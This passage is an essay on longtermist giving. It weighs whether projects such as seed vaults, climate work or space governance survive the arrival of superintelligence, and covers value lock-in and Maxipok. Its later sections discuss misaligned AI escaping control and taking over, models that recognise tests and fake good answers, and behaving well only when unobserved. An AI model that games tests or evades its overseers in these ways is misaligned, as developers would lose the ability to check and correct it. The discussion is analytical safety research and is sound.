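If superintelligence arrives, nobody dies, and people stay in charge of it (outcome B), the donor's seeds could still do no good in 2526. The project would wash out if later generations lost interest and let the freezers fail, because the 26th century would then look the same as if the donor had kept the money. It would become obsolete if the seeds kept perfectly but a superintelligence could by then rebuild any lost crop from its recorded genome, or design a better one, for almost nothing. Farmers would then get what they need whether or not anybody had stored seeds.

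The donor can make washing out less likely with a second site, an endowment and a treaty, which would all help the seed collection last. These wouldn't prevent obsolescence, because a superintelligence that can make new crops could do so regardless of how well the old seeds had kept. A project avoids obsolescence if its benefits come before the transition, or if it changes something that a superintelligence wouldn't provide anyway, such as the purposes people give the superintelligence.

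### How a choice made now could last

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has always been in flux. But in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works, he argues that past flux is poor evidence about the future because its main causes may soon disappear. He compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

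*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists some of those causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. It defines lock-in as a shift from notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run to a much smaller set of possibilities. A locked-in feature can still change. In MacAskill's example, whether the US or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence could matter for ever, even if the winner's system of government later changed a great deal.

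AI could make institutions last by enforcing them. A government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to be permanent could train an AI system to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and then build every military and police robot to obey that system. It could keep copies of the system in many places so that no single accident would destroy them all. Because the system's aims might drift as it learned, the government could also periodically reload the original version to check the current one. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them.

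Many regimes have ended when their rulers died, and AI might remove that limit too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could choose the preferences of new people and new AI systems might not need the police, since everybody would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, if each generation designs the next to share its moral views, the views that happen to be common when this becomes possible could last indefinitely.

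Space settlement could make the distribution of power between groups permanent. Attacking another star system may be much harder than defending one, because of the distances, the difficulty of aiming across light years and the defender's ability to put up clouds of dust. If so, whoever first holds a star could keep it. MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research, because the Sun gives out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

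Nobody needs all these technologies at the start. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive event could therefore come well before anyone can make an institution permanent. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value (measured by its variance) to disappear this century, most of it for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

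### Reasons to doubt it

Hutchinson still suspects that the effects of almost everything except extinction fade over time. She grants that immortal rulers would make lock-in easier. But new technology has also upset balances of power in the past, and advanced AI will bring an unusual amount of it very quickly, so the transition might erase the effects of earlier efforts instead of preserving them. Hutchinson isn't sure how far to trust this intuition, since the world after superintelligence may be so unfamiliar that we can learn little about it from past experience.

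Preventing extinction is a less clear exception than it looks. Ben Millwood argues in reply that it has a huge long-run effect only if the time of perils hypothesis is true. Many people who believe the hypothesis rely on space settlement to end the danger, and Millwood points out that the distances between settlements might also protect ideas and social structures. Someone could still believe that survival will last and little else will, but they would need a separate argument for that.

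Lock-in could also fail because no single power gains control. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but that competition between them might keep things changing. He calls his own main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflates two different processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the other, nobody is in control, and long competition leaves the "fittest" values most common. Values could stop changing either way, but if competition determines which values last, today's choices may matter very little.

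An AI system that never changed its goals would still keep learning, and what it learned could change how it interpreted them. A constitution that protects "persons" might come to mean something its drafters never intended once there were a thousand kinds of digital mind. This makes it doubtful that anyone could fix a detailed set of values for a million years. Such shifts in meaning are less of a problem for cruder kinds of lock-in, such as one group holding all the power.

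The objection most relevant to the donor comes from Vasco Grilo, another of Hutchinson's readers. Even if the European Union's ban on keeping hens in battery cages lasts forever, he argues, it doesn't follow that the benefits of campaigning for it do. He thinks that without the last $10,000 of campaigning, the expected number of caged hens a million years from now would have been the same, because the change would have come anyway. He estimates that a successful ban speeds up the move to cage-free farming by about 3 to 10 years. So an altruist's effort has a lasting effect only if the result lasts and would never have come about without the effort.

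But speeding up a reform can have a permanent effect if lock-in happens after the reform passes but before it would otherwise have passed. Suppose extra campaigning would bring a reform in 2035 instead of 2040, and that each year there is a 2% chance of the world's rules becoming permanent. If the rules can still change in 2035, there is about a 10% chance that they become permanent within the next five years, in which case they would include the reform only because of the campaign. In a 2025 debate, MacAskill described a similar "billiards dynamic", in which today's choices matter mostly by influencing a later lock-in. The argument works only for reforms that would still matter after the transition, and a ban on battery cages may not be one of them.

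### Preventing catastrophe is not the only long-run aim

If some things other than extinction have permanent effects, longtermists may have concentrated too much on existential risk. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people trying to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* against making this the sole priority.

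They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and P₁ the chance with it. Let W₀ and W₁ be how good the future would be, without and with the action, if there is no catastrophe. The total gain is

(P₁ − P₀)W₀ + P₁(W₁ − W₀)

The first term is the action's benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is its benefit from improving the future if civilisation survives.

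In one example, terrorists could kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral variety, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. If a good future is worth 100, the lower extinction risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, while the worse future subtracts 5. Under Maxipok, an altruist should still support the government. If it instead removed a 10% risk, the gain would be 10 and the loss 5, and an altruist should support it on this calculation too.

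Maxipok would be right if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing anyone did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. They consider three reasons to believe it, and reject each one or find it too weak.

Bostrom suggested that any good enough civilisation will gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could work out what is morally best and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments in case they changed his mind.

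Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling that is easy to reach. A hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth sounds close to the best possible future, and few of us would trade a guarantee of it for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. But value seems to have no matching floor, since more suffering always makes a terrible world worse. The ceiling would then give Maxipok little support, because bad futures could still vary enormously in value, and even a tiny chance of the worst ones could make human survival undesirable on balance.

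Their last candidate is that the best use of matter and energy may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so that a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this. Even if it is true, different groups may each control part of space, and only some may use their part well. The future could then have any fraction of the best possible value, depending on how much space those groups control, and an altruist could hope to increase those groups' share slightly.

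Defenders of Maxipok have some good replies. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so it can still be useful despite an invented counterexample if it gives good advice in most real cases. Many bad lock-ins might also destroy over 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes that a follower of Maxipok would already try to prevent. Governments that could never agree on which values to spread might still agree not to kill everyone. And if resources end up split between thousands of groups instead of two or three, it may be very hard to change how well they are used on average.

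I find these replies strong enough to defend Maxipok as a habit, but not as a reason to ignore everything else. MacAskill and Assadi make a point about washing out that matters more for the sceptic about long-run planning. If you think that only extinction has lasting effects, you should try to keep some civilisation of earthly origin going. An AI takeover wouldn't end that civilisation, since the AI systems would carry on, so work on controlling AI would lose its long-run justification. A longtermist who prefers that work to everything else therefore already believes that a change in who directs the future can last, and needs a reason for thinking that no other such change can.

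They suggest that altruists work on "grand challenges" instead of following Maxipok. A grand challenge is an event in which people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their candidates include the rights of digital minds, how space is governed and the institutions in place during the transition.

### How longtermists have divided

During EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, readers voted on whether an extra worker or donor would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by making the futures in which we survive more valuable. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it could count as survival if an AI system killed every human and settled the galaxy. MacAskill warned that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving futures rather than preventing extinction. Some readers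 ignored the definition and voted on human extinction instead.

Estimates of the chance of total extinction this century varied widely. In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, one contributor put it at much less than 1%. MacAskill guessed 1–5% for passing a point of no return, but a year later he gave a figure of under 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere without an enforced moratorium, and he didn't expect the AI systems to matter morally.

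Much of the debate was over whether anyone knows how to improve the future. Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions are far more likely to fade than those of preventing extinction, unless values and institutions will soon be locked in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave a calculation.

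MacAskill's other reply was that hardly anyone works on better futures, whereas nearly everyone has a reason to prevent extinction. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, reducing the chance of everyone in the country dying by 0.1 percentage points is worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks the figure shows how much concern society could mobilise once the dangers seem real. Toby Tremlett, who ran the event, doubted that a value officials use for small risks could support such a conclusion. I think he's right about the trillion dollars, but the broader point doesn't depend on that figure, because far more people will pay to stay alive than to influence how someone uses another galaxy.

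MacAskill also pointed to the history of work on AI takeover. Ten years earlier, the field had seemed hopeless to him, with almost nowhere to work or donate, but it now has dozens of organisations. This is a fair reason to fund some exploration of better-futures work. It is weaker evidence that such work will succeed, because research on controlling AI benefited once there were real AI systems to experiment on, and researchers can't run experiments on the world centuries from now.

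Many voters remained doubtful. In Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, several said that improving the future might be more important than preventing extinction but was much harder to do. Tremlett was also morally uneasy about doing much more than making sure there is a future, because one he would have thought fine a century ago would probably look bad to him now. The forum member jackva thought the debate had little practical use, since few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims. That is true of work such as slowing AI development, which gives people more time both to avoid a takeover and to design better institutions, but not of the seeds or of rules for dividing up the stars.

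A small survey from 2026 gives some idea of where opinion has moved. MacAskill asked people at a February meeting on existential security how they would rank nine areas if they were assigning a highly capable person who could work on anything. The combined ranking was:

1. People using AI to concentrate power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decisions, tied with government after superhuman AI
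5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The welfare and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other)
9. Space governance

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of people at the meeting. The ranking also doesn't show how much money and work each area should get. He thinks the community still puts 10 to 100 times as much into AI safety as into work on the concentration of power, so some respondents may have been trying to correct that imbalance.

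### How much of an effect to expect

The donor needs a way to combine washing out, obsolescence and lock-in with the chances of the five outcomes. For each outcome, estimate the persistence of the project, which is the share of its intended effect that would remain. Then multiply each share by the probability of its outcome and add up the results:

expected persistence = p(A)s(A) + p(B)s(B) + p(C)s(C) + p(D)s(D) + p(E)s(E)

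In an invented example, the seeds have a persistence of 1 in A, where no superintelligence arrives before 2526 and people are still here. Their persistence is 0.1 in B, where AI would probably make them obsolete, and 0.1 in C, where AI systems rule and the survivors may be unable to farm. It is 0 in D and E, where there are no people. An attempt to shape the values of AI systems has a persistence of 0.1 in A, where there is no superintelligence to carry the values forward, and 0.5 in B, where superintelligence might lock them in. It is 0.2 in C and D, because a system that takes over might keep some of the values its makers tried to teach it, and 0 in E.

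Suppose the probabilities of A to E are 30%, 40%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The seeds score

0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.36

and the work on AI values scores

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.28

If the probabilities are instead 5%, 45%, 25%, 20% and 5%, the figure for the seeds falls to 0.12 and the figure for the work on AI values rises to 0.32.

Almost all of the change comes from outcome A. With the other four outcomes in the same proportions as in the first set of odds, the seeds score higher only if the chance of A is above about 24%. That is a high probability for 500 years without superintelligence, since even the latest survey date quoted earlier (2098, for the automation of every occupation) is more than 400 years before the end of that period. The chance of human extinction matters less. Moving ten percentage points from B to D lowers the seeds' score by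 0.01, because they already lose most of their value in B.

To find a project's expected value, the donor has to multiply its expected persistence by the size of the benefit and by the chance that the money brings it about. At the second set of odds, seeds that would save 1,000 lives are worth an expected 120 lives. Suppose better AI values would be worth a trillion lives if they lasted, and $1 million has a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing them about. The expected value is then 320 lives. If the chance is one in 100 billion, it is about three lives, and nobody can tell from a research proposal which of the two chances is right.

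The donor might also push the future in the wrong direction. If influence on AI values is helpful 55% of the time and equally harmful the other 45%, the net benefit falls to a tenth, from 320 lives to 32. The seeds carry little of this risk. The donor needs a much better reason to think a project's effect is good if it lasts forever than if it fades, because nobody will be able to correct a mistake.

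### Projects that assume a human future

The table applies the rule to five other kinds of work and counts only effects that would reach people or animals in 2526. The persistence figures are guesses, like those in the example, and the reasons for them follow.

| Project | A | B | C | D | E | Score if A is 30% | Score if A is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
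| Burying nuclear waste | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rules for settling space | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Speeding up a cage ban | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Limits on political power | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

**Climate mitigation.** Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will still be in the air in 2526, so in a world without superintelligence the benefit of cutting emissions lasts. MacAskill expects advanced technology to let society predict and manage almost any environmental risk, including floods and droughts. If so, a civilisation with a superintelligence could adapt to the warming or remove the carbon from the air. Lost species and ice sheets might be harder to replace, so the table gives climate work 0.2 in B and the seeds 0.1. Climate work also has a better chance than the seeds in C, because survivors would benefit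 from a stable climate whether or not they farmed. They wouldn't benefit if AI systems destroyed the biosphere and kept them in a shelter.

None of this is a reason to stop cutting emissions. Much of the benefit comes in the next few decades, to people already alive, and superintelligence can't undo deaths from heatwaves that happen before it arrives. The sceptic's argument weakens the case only for benefits that come after the transition. It does count against expensive schemes that would bring benefits only after 2100.

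**Seed vaults and nuclear waste planning** are mostly insurance for people who can't solve the problem themselves. Plutonium-239, one of the longer-lived dangers in spent fuel, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and American planners have considered how to warn people away from a repository in New Mexico for 10,000 years, by which time nobody may read English. A society with obedient superintelligence wouldn't need the warning and could probably make the waste safe. The planning is most valuable if outcome A includes a collapse of civilisation after which people forget what is underground. A high chance of superintelligence makes that future less likely, though people in outcome C might also lack the knowledge or freedom to clean up the waste.

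Both also have uses that don't depend on the distant future. Burial keeps waste away from people now. Scientists took seeds out of the Svalbard vault in Norway in 2015, only seven years after it opened, because the Syrian war had cut them off from a collection near Aleppo. The donor's store would keep more of its value if farmers and breeders could use its seeds from the first year.

**Space governance.** Rules about who may claim other star systems would matter little in 2526 if no superintelligence had arrived, because few people would have gone to the stars and later governments would have had centuries to rewrite them. In B, they might matter more than almost anything else. If the first to reach a resource may keep it, the groups most powerful when settlement begins could keep most of space indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill and Assadi suggest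 a temporary ban on claiming or settling resources beyond Earth, so that nobody has to divide them permanently in a hurry.

Hutchinson doubted that the first settlers would have such an advantage, since later and faster spacecraft could overtake them. Whether later craft can do so depends on how fast the first ones are. A craft travelling at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light years away, and one at 99% of light speed could leave 98 years later and still arrive first. But if the first craft travels at 99%, one at 99.9% has to leave within 11 months to arrive first. If the early spacecraft are anywhere near as fast as MacAskill expects, there will be little time to correct a bad start.

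Space governance is vulnerable because a treaty has to survive the transition to superintelligence. A Forethought podcast with the researcher Avi Parrack discusses why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the US could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. A country in that position might ignore an old agreement, and AI systems that had taken over would have even less reason to respect one. This may be part of why space governance came last among MacAskill's 16 respondents, even though it is one of his two main routes to lock-in.

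**Animal welfare.** Grilo's argument suggests that speeding up a ban on cages has almost no effect in 2526, whether or not superintelligence arrives. The table lists its effect in B as 0.05, the product of a one-in-ten chance that the rules for farm animals become permanent in the years gained and a one-in-two chance that they still matter. Even this may be too high, because an animal's brain uses energy and adds nothing to the meat, so a civilisation with superintelligence could probably grow meat more cheaply without one. A campaign for hens is still worthwhile for the hens that get out of their cages in the next ten years, and most of those benefits come before any plausible date for the transition or shortly after it.

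The campaign could score higher if it influences how AI systems regard animals. People might settle other planets with wild ecosystems full of suffering, or create digital minds and treat them as they now treat livestock. Several voters in the 2025 debate gave these risks as a reason to improve the future before trying to extend it. The forum later considered a debate, described in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, on whether a world where AI goes well for humans will also go well for other sentient beings. If it won't, getting concern for animals into the documents and data that companies use to train AI counts as work on AI values and scores nearer 0.3 than 0.02. But customers may object to a model that lectures them about what they eat, and a company could respond by training the concern out.

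**Institutional and moral reform.** MacAskill offers the American founders as a possible success. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for more than two centuries. If the US leads in superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the far future in a direction they would have liked. The example is encouraging, but he chose it knowing how it had turned out. France adopted its first written constitution in 1791 and has had more than a dozen since. Nobody in 1791 could have been confident which country's constitution would last.

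Reforms that govern the transition itself probably have the best chance of lasting. MacAskill and Assadi propose spreading power over advanced AI between several countries and companies, and requiring governments to reauthorise major laws on space and digital rights periodically. Lawmakers can write a reauthorisation clause without knowing what is best. The clause also keeps the question open, which partly addresses Tremlett's worry about imposing today's values on later centuries. But the people with the most power to repeal the clause will be those it was meant to restrain, and their AI advisers may tell them how to do it.

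Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser who took part in the 2025 symposium, wrote more bluntly that changing the long-run trajectory is roughly a power grab by people with a certain set of values. Powerful people already compete hard for power, so he thought altruists would face the least resistance if they sought changes that take effect only later. This could work for control of distant stars, which few people are fighting over yet, but is unlikely to work for control of advanced AI, which governments and companies want now.

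MacAskill says in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the case for improving the future depends on the concrete actions people can take, and that the ones he lists are only potential actions at this stage. A donor can already buy a freezer and fill it with seeds, but nobody yet knows a reliable way to make a constitution outlast the arrival of superintelligence. The first money spent on institutional reform will therefore mostly go to finding out whether one exists.

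## Work meant for a future that humans do not direct

Every project in the last section's table scores zero if humans go extinct, and three of the five also score zero if people survive under AI rule. At the more pessimistic odds in that section, outcomes C, D and E have a combined probability of 50%. A donor who accepts those odds might want to fund something that would still do good in those three outcomes. A few altruists have proposed such projects, mostly as insurance in case attempts to keep AI under human control fail.

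### Making a misaligned AI less harmful

Some powerful, misaligned AI systems would be much worse than others if they escaped their developers' control. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden lists traits he would want even a misaligned system to have, and proposes research on how training produces them.

The most obvious is a lack of spite. A spiteful agent values frustrating other agents' wishes for its own sake, as a sadist does. A system that only seeks resources may kill people who are in its way, but it has no reason to keep them alive to hurt them.

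Another useful trait is diminishing returns to resources, so that each extra galaxy matters less to the system than the one before. Suppose an escaped system can either accept a deal that gives it a tenth of everything it could reach, or attempt a takeover with a 20% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the takeover is worth 0.2 and the deal 0.1, so it attacks. If it values them by the square root of the amount, the takeover is still worth 0.2 but the deal is worth 0.32, so it accepts the deal. Besides making a takeover less harmful, the trait could therefore prevent one if humans still have something to bargain with.

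Finnveden also mentions Bostrom's idea of "porous" values. A system with porous values has some wish that others can grant with very few resources in exchange for its cooperation. Finally, he would like the system to care a little about people getting what they want, enough to leave them a small utopia while it uses the rest of the universe. Developers might encourage this by treating AI systems well, since a system that has absorbed human ideas of justice might treat people well in return.

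These traits matter in outcomes C and D but not in E. In C they affect how the survivors live, and in D they affect how the AI system treats aliens or any other AI systems it meets.

One objection is that if training can't secure the main goal, it may not secure these traits either. Finnveden replies that the main goal could be unusually hard to secure, because corrigibility (accepting correction) may be an unnatural property and human values are too complicated to instil by luck. A lack of spite is simple and fits with most goals, so it could be common under some kinds of training.

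This reply helps less if the failures have a common cause. Suppose a training method makes AI systems controllable in 80% of cases and free of spite in 95%. If the failures are unrelated, 95% of the uncontrollable systems are still free of spite. If spite appears only in uncontrollable systems, the figure falls to 75%, because the spiteful 5% are all among the uncontrollable 20%. The objection weakens the case for trait research, but would defeat it only if nearly all uncontrollable systems were also spiteful.

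Developers also struggle to know whether a trait will last. The situations they can use for training are ones where humans are still in charge, but the traits matter when humans no longer are. Finnveden worries that such training may fix a model's behaviour only in the cases developers can test. He has more hope for traits that often appear without targeted training. Developers could train several models in very different ways, test them all and deploy the best one. He calls this a "hail-mary effort", because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

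Perez and colleagues have already used a version of this method. They had language models write large numbers of questions to measure inclinations that developers hadn't deliberately trained, and compared models of different sizes, with and without training on human feedback. They also checked whether models changed their answers to suit what users had said about themselves. Finnveden would extend this by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, with models that have also played games that reward cooperation. Spite seems more likely to develop in the first group. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. But the same research might also lead to ways of making AI systems accept correction, which could help prevent the takeover.

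### Preventing vast suffering

Spite is a particular concern for people who study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Some of them rank preventing such futures above preventing extinction. Suppose an empty future has a value of 0, a good one 100 and one full of suffering −100.שifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future then adds 1 to the expected value, while shifting 0.1 points from the suffering future to an empty one adds 0.1. But if the suffering future has a value of −10,000, because it is enormous or because suffering counts for more than happiness, the second shift adds 10.

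MacAskill and Assadi's suggestion that value has an upper limit but no lower limit would support the larger number. Someone who thinks happiness could be as vast and intense as suffering would choose the smaller one. Someone who cares only about suffering might prefer an empty universe to a good future with a slight risk of torture. Many people take this as a reason not to give suffering complete priority.

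A misaligned AI might cause suffering, rather than simply ignore people, if its goals were close to human values but slightly wrong. The writer Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss. A system that pursues only paperclip production has no use for conscious beings, but one that has learned human values with one serious error might keep billions of people alive in terrible conditions. A small version of this happened in 2019, when a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The model learned to write the kind of text that raters had been told to score lowest.

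People testing a system for release would probably notice such an obvious error. Near misses still complicate Finnveden's plan, because a system with a distorted concern for humans could be worse for them than a system with none.

Conflict between powerful agents is another possible cause. Suppose one AI system protects a population of people, and a rival threatens to torture them unless the first system gives up a star. Researchers have proposed a defence called a surrogate goal. Before any threat arrives, the first system adopts an extra goal, such as preserving a worthless metal sphere, and commits to giving up as much to save the sphere as it would to save the people. The rival can then gain just as much by threatening the sphere, and if negotiations fail, it destroys the sphere instead of torturing people.

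This works only if the rival believes the commitment and the system keeps it. The new goal must also not make the system easier to extort. Finnveden suggests giving surrogate goals to present-day language models and checking whether the models try to preserve them when designing their successors. This research could help in C and D, and also in B if cruel people end up in charge of AI. It does not help in E unless a later civilisation uses it, because nobody on Earth would be making threats.

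### Letters to a future AI

A much cheaper idea is to ask the AI to spare us. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an appeal giving superintelligence reasons to preserve humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it, hoping the text would end up in the data that companies use to train AI systems. He admits that the attempt is probably quixotic.

He writes for a reader that neither loves nor hates people, so many of the arguments appeal to its self-interest:

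- Killing everyone is expensive to undo. If the system later found a use for humans and recreated them, they would trust it less.
- The system may be in a simulation that its makers are using to test it.
- Its makers may have hidden safeguards in it, or another AI system that is loyal to humans may be waiting out of sight.
- Aliens may have picked up Earth's radio signals, and may judge the system by how it treated its creators.
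- The system will have to send agents to distant stars, where the speed of light stops it from controlling them closely. A norm against killing one's creators would protect it from them.

None of these has to be likely, because sparing people would use very little of an AI system's resources. If it uses a billionth of them, a system that values resources in proportion to their amount should spare people whenever doing so lowers its chance of losing everything by more than one in a billion.

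Equally small probabilities also count in favour of killing people. People who were spared might build a rival AI, and whoever runs the simulation might reward the system that expands fastest. A superintelligence could weigh all this up without a letter, and Chakrabarti concedes that it will probably already know the arguments and be able to refute them. Even a good argument from self-interest appeals only to what the system already wants, so the argument will stop working if the system becomes confident that it is safe.

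The letter might have more effect as training data than as persuasion, because language models pick up attitudes as well as facts from the text they are trained on. But one text among trillions of words is unlikely to make much difference, and no experiment has shown that such letters change a model's behaviour.

If a letter succeeded, it would turn outcome D into outcome C. Chakrabarti asks only for a postponement, perhaps of hundreds of years, which would be about long enough for somebody to plant the donor's seeds in 2526. The main danger is that models might learn from such letters to suspect a test whenever they seem free to misbehave. Models might then behave well until they were sure nobody was testing them, and developers would learn less from their tests.

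### Records for whoever comes next

In outcome E there is no AI system to reason with. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes leaving a record for whatever intelligent species evolves after us. The record would include human DNA and much of human culture, in the hope that the finders would bring humans back. It would also include a warning about what went wrong. Most other archives are for people. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), for example, describes a lunar archive that would help human survivors rebuild.

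Turchin and Denkenberger expect a new species to need about 100 million years, and they cite an estimate that complex life has about 600 million left. Few places on Earth would preserve a record for 100 million years, but the Moon changes very slowly. Micrometeorites wear away 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of its surface per million years, or 2 to 4 centimetres in 100 million. Larger meteorites are more dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a one-kilogram meteorite hits any given ten-metre square about once in 25 million years, which implies a 98% chance of at least one hit in 100 million. Burying the record one or two metres down would probably protect it, and the Soviet lander Luna 24 already drilled two metres into the Moon in 1976.

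The data would take up little space. Turchin and Denkenberger want at least 100 gigabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 gigabytes, and a human genome 0.7. Frozen tissue is harder to preserve because it needs a constant temperature below −196°C. On the Moon, it would have to be stored in a polar crater that never gets sunlight.

Finders also need something to point them to the record. A marker visible from Earth through a one-metre telescope would need craters about 500 metres wide, and making them would take nuclear weapons or projectiles weighing many thousands of tons. Foil or a pattern of small craters would be far cheaper, but the finders probably wouldn't notice either until they had spacecraft.

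Sending a payload of up to one kilogram to the Moon on someone else's lander would cost about $1 million, and a specially designed lander would cost about $1 billion. Turchin and Denkenberger call the chance that a single cheap message brings humans back "minuscule". The Arch Mission Foundation has tried the cheap method anyway, and promised in an interview with Scientific American that its Lunar Library would be there "forever, literally". The first library, with 30 million pages, did not land successfully in 2019. According to Astrobotic, a second with 60 million pages was due to fly on the company's Peregrine lander in 2024, but Peregrine leaked propellant and never reached the Moon. Another company's lander delivered a data-storage unit that February, though according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth*, the lander came to rest on its side.

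The record would help only if a catastrophe killed all humans but left other complex life, and a new species then evolved, found the record and was willing to use it. Even then, the warning in the record may be worth more than the DNA. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that bringing humans back might add little value once another civilisation exists, unless the message makes that civilisation safer.

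By a rough calculation, a $1 million record carrying the warning would do as much good as $1 million of AI research if it had a one-in-36,000 chance of being found in time. This assumes that outcome E has a probability of 5%, that a new species then evolves with a probability of 57% (the earlier estimate for 500 million years), that its future would be worth as much as ours, and that a warning found in time would cut its risk of extinction by one percentage point. The figure for AI research comes from the earlier example with a time of perils, in which $1 million lowered this century's risk by about one part in 125 million. Nobody knows whether the "minuscule" chance is higher or lower than one in 36,000.

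Even the one-percentage-point cut may be an overestimate, because a warning written today can't describe a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a recorder on the Moon that would store news from Earth until the signal stopped, but that mission would be much more expensive. The record would also be useless after an AI takeover, because the AI systems in charge of the Earth would already have the data, and a new species would be unlikely to get the chance to evolve under them.

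The finders might also read everything and leave humans extinct. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the plan to a prisoner's dilemma between two civilisations that never meet. Both gain if they cooperate, but the finders can take the benefit and do nothing in return.

### Cooperating with agents nobody will meet

Some philosophers think you should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if the other player reasons almost exactly as you do, because your choice is good evidence of theirs. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, applies this idea to the whole universe. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can see, so it may contain many agents who think like us but value different things. If we do something good by their standards, this is evidence that they are doing something good by ours. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens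 and AGIs*, explain that this works even if the agents never observe one another.

Suppose you can produce either two units of what you value or three units of what a distant agent values, and the agent has the same choice. Let p be the probability that it helps you if you help it, and q the probability that it helps you if you don't. Helping is worth 3p to you and refusing is worth 2 + 3q, so you should help if

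p − q > 2/3

If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, helping is worth 2.85 and refusing is worth 2.15. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, helping is worth 1.8 and refusing is worth 3.2. Causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, recommends refusing in both cases because your choice cannot affect the distant agent.

Nobody knows what distant agents want. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this problem as a kind of bargaining in which each agent must choose a compromise while uncertain about the others' values and circumstances.

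ECL could affect what happens to humans after a takeover. Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that a misaligned AI would spare people because of trade with distant civilisations. Some of these civilisations might care about us, and the AI might treat us well because it expects them to do something it values. This is more likely if the AI uses a decision theory that recommends this kind of cooperation, which developers might be able to influence through training.

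DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, gives a serious reason for doubt, which is that your choices may be much stronger evidence about agents who share your values than about those who don't. Suppose 100 other agents share your values, 100 have different ones, and all of them face the choice above. If your helping raises the probability that each of them helps by 0.9, you gain an expected 270 units from the agents with different values and lose 182, because you and the agents who share your values have stopped producing what you value. If it raises the probability for the agents with different values by only 0.1, you gain 30 and still lose 182. DiGiovanni thinks such a gap is plausible, so humans and early AI systems probably shouldn't base decisions on ECL.

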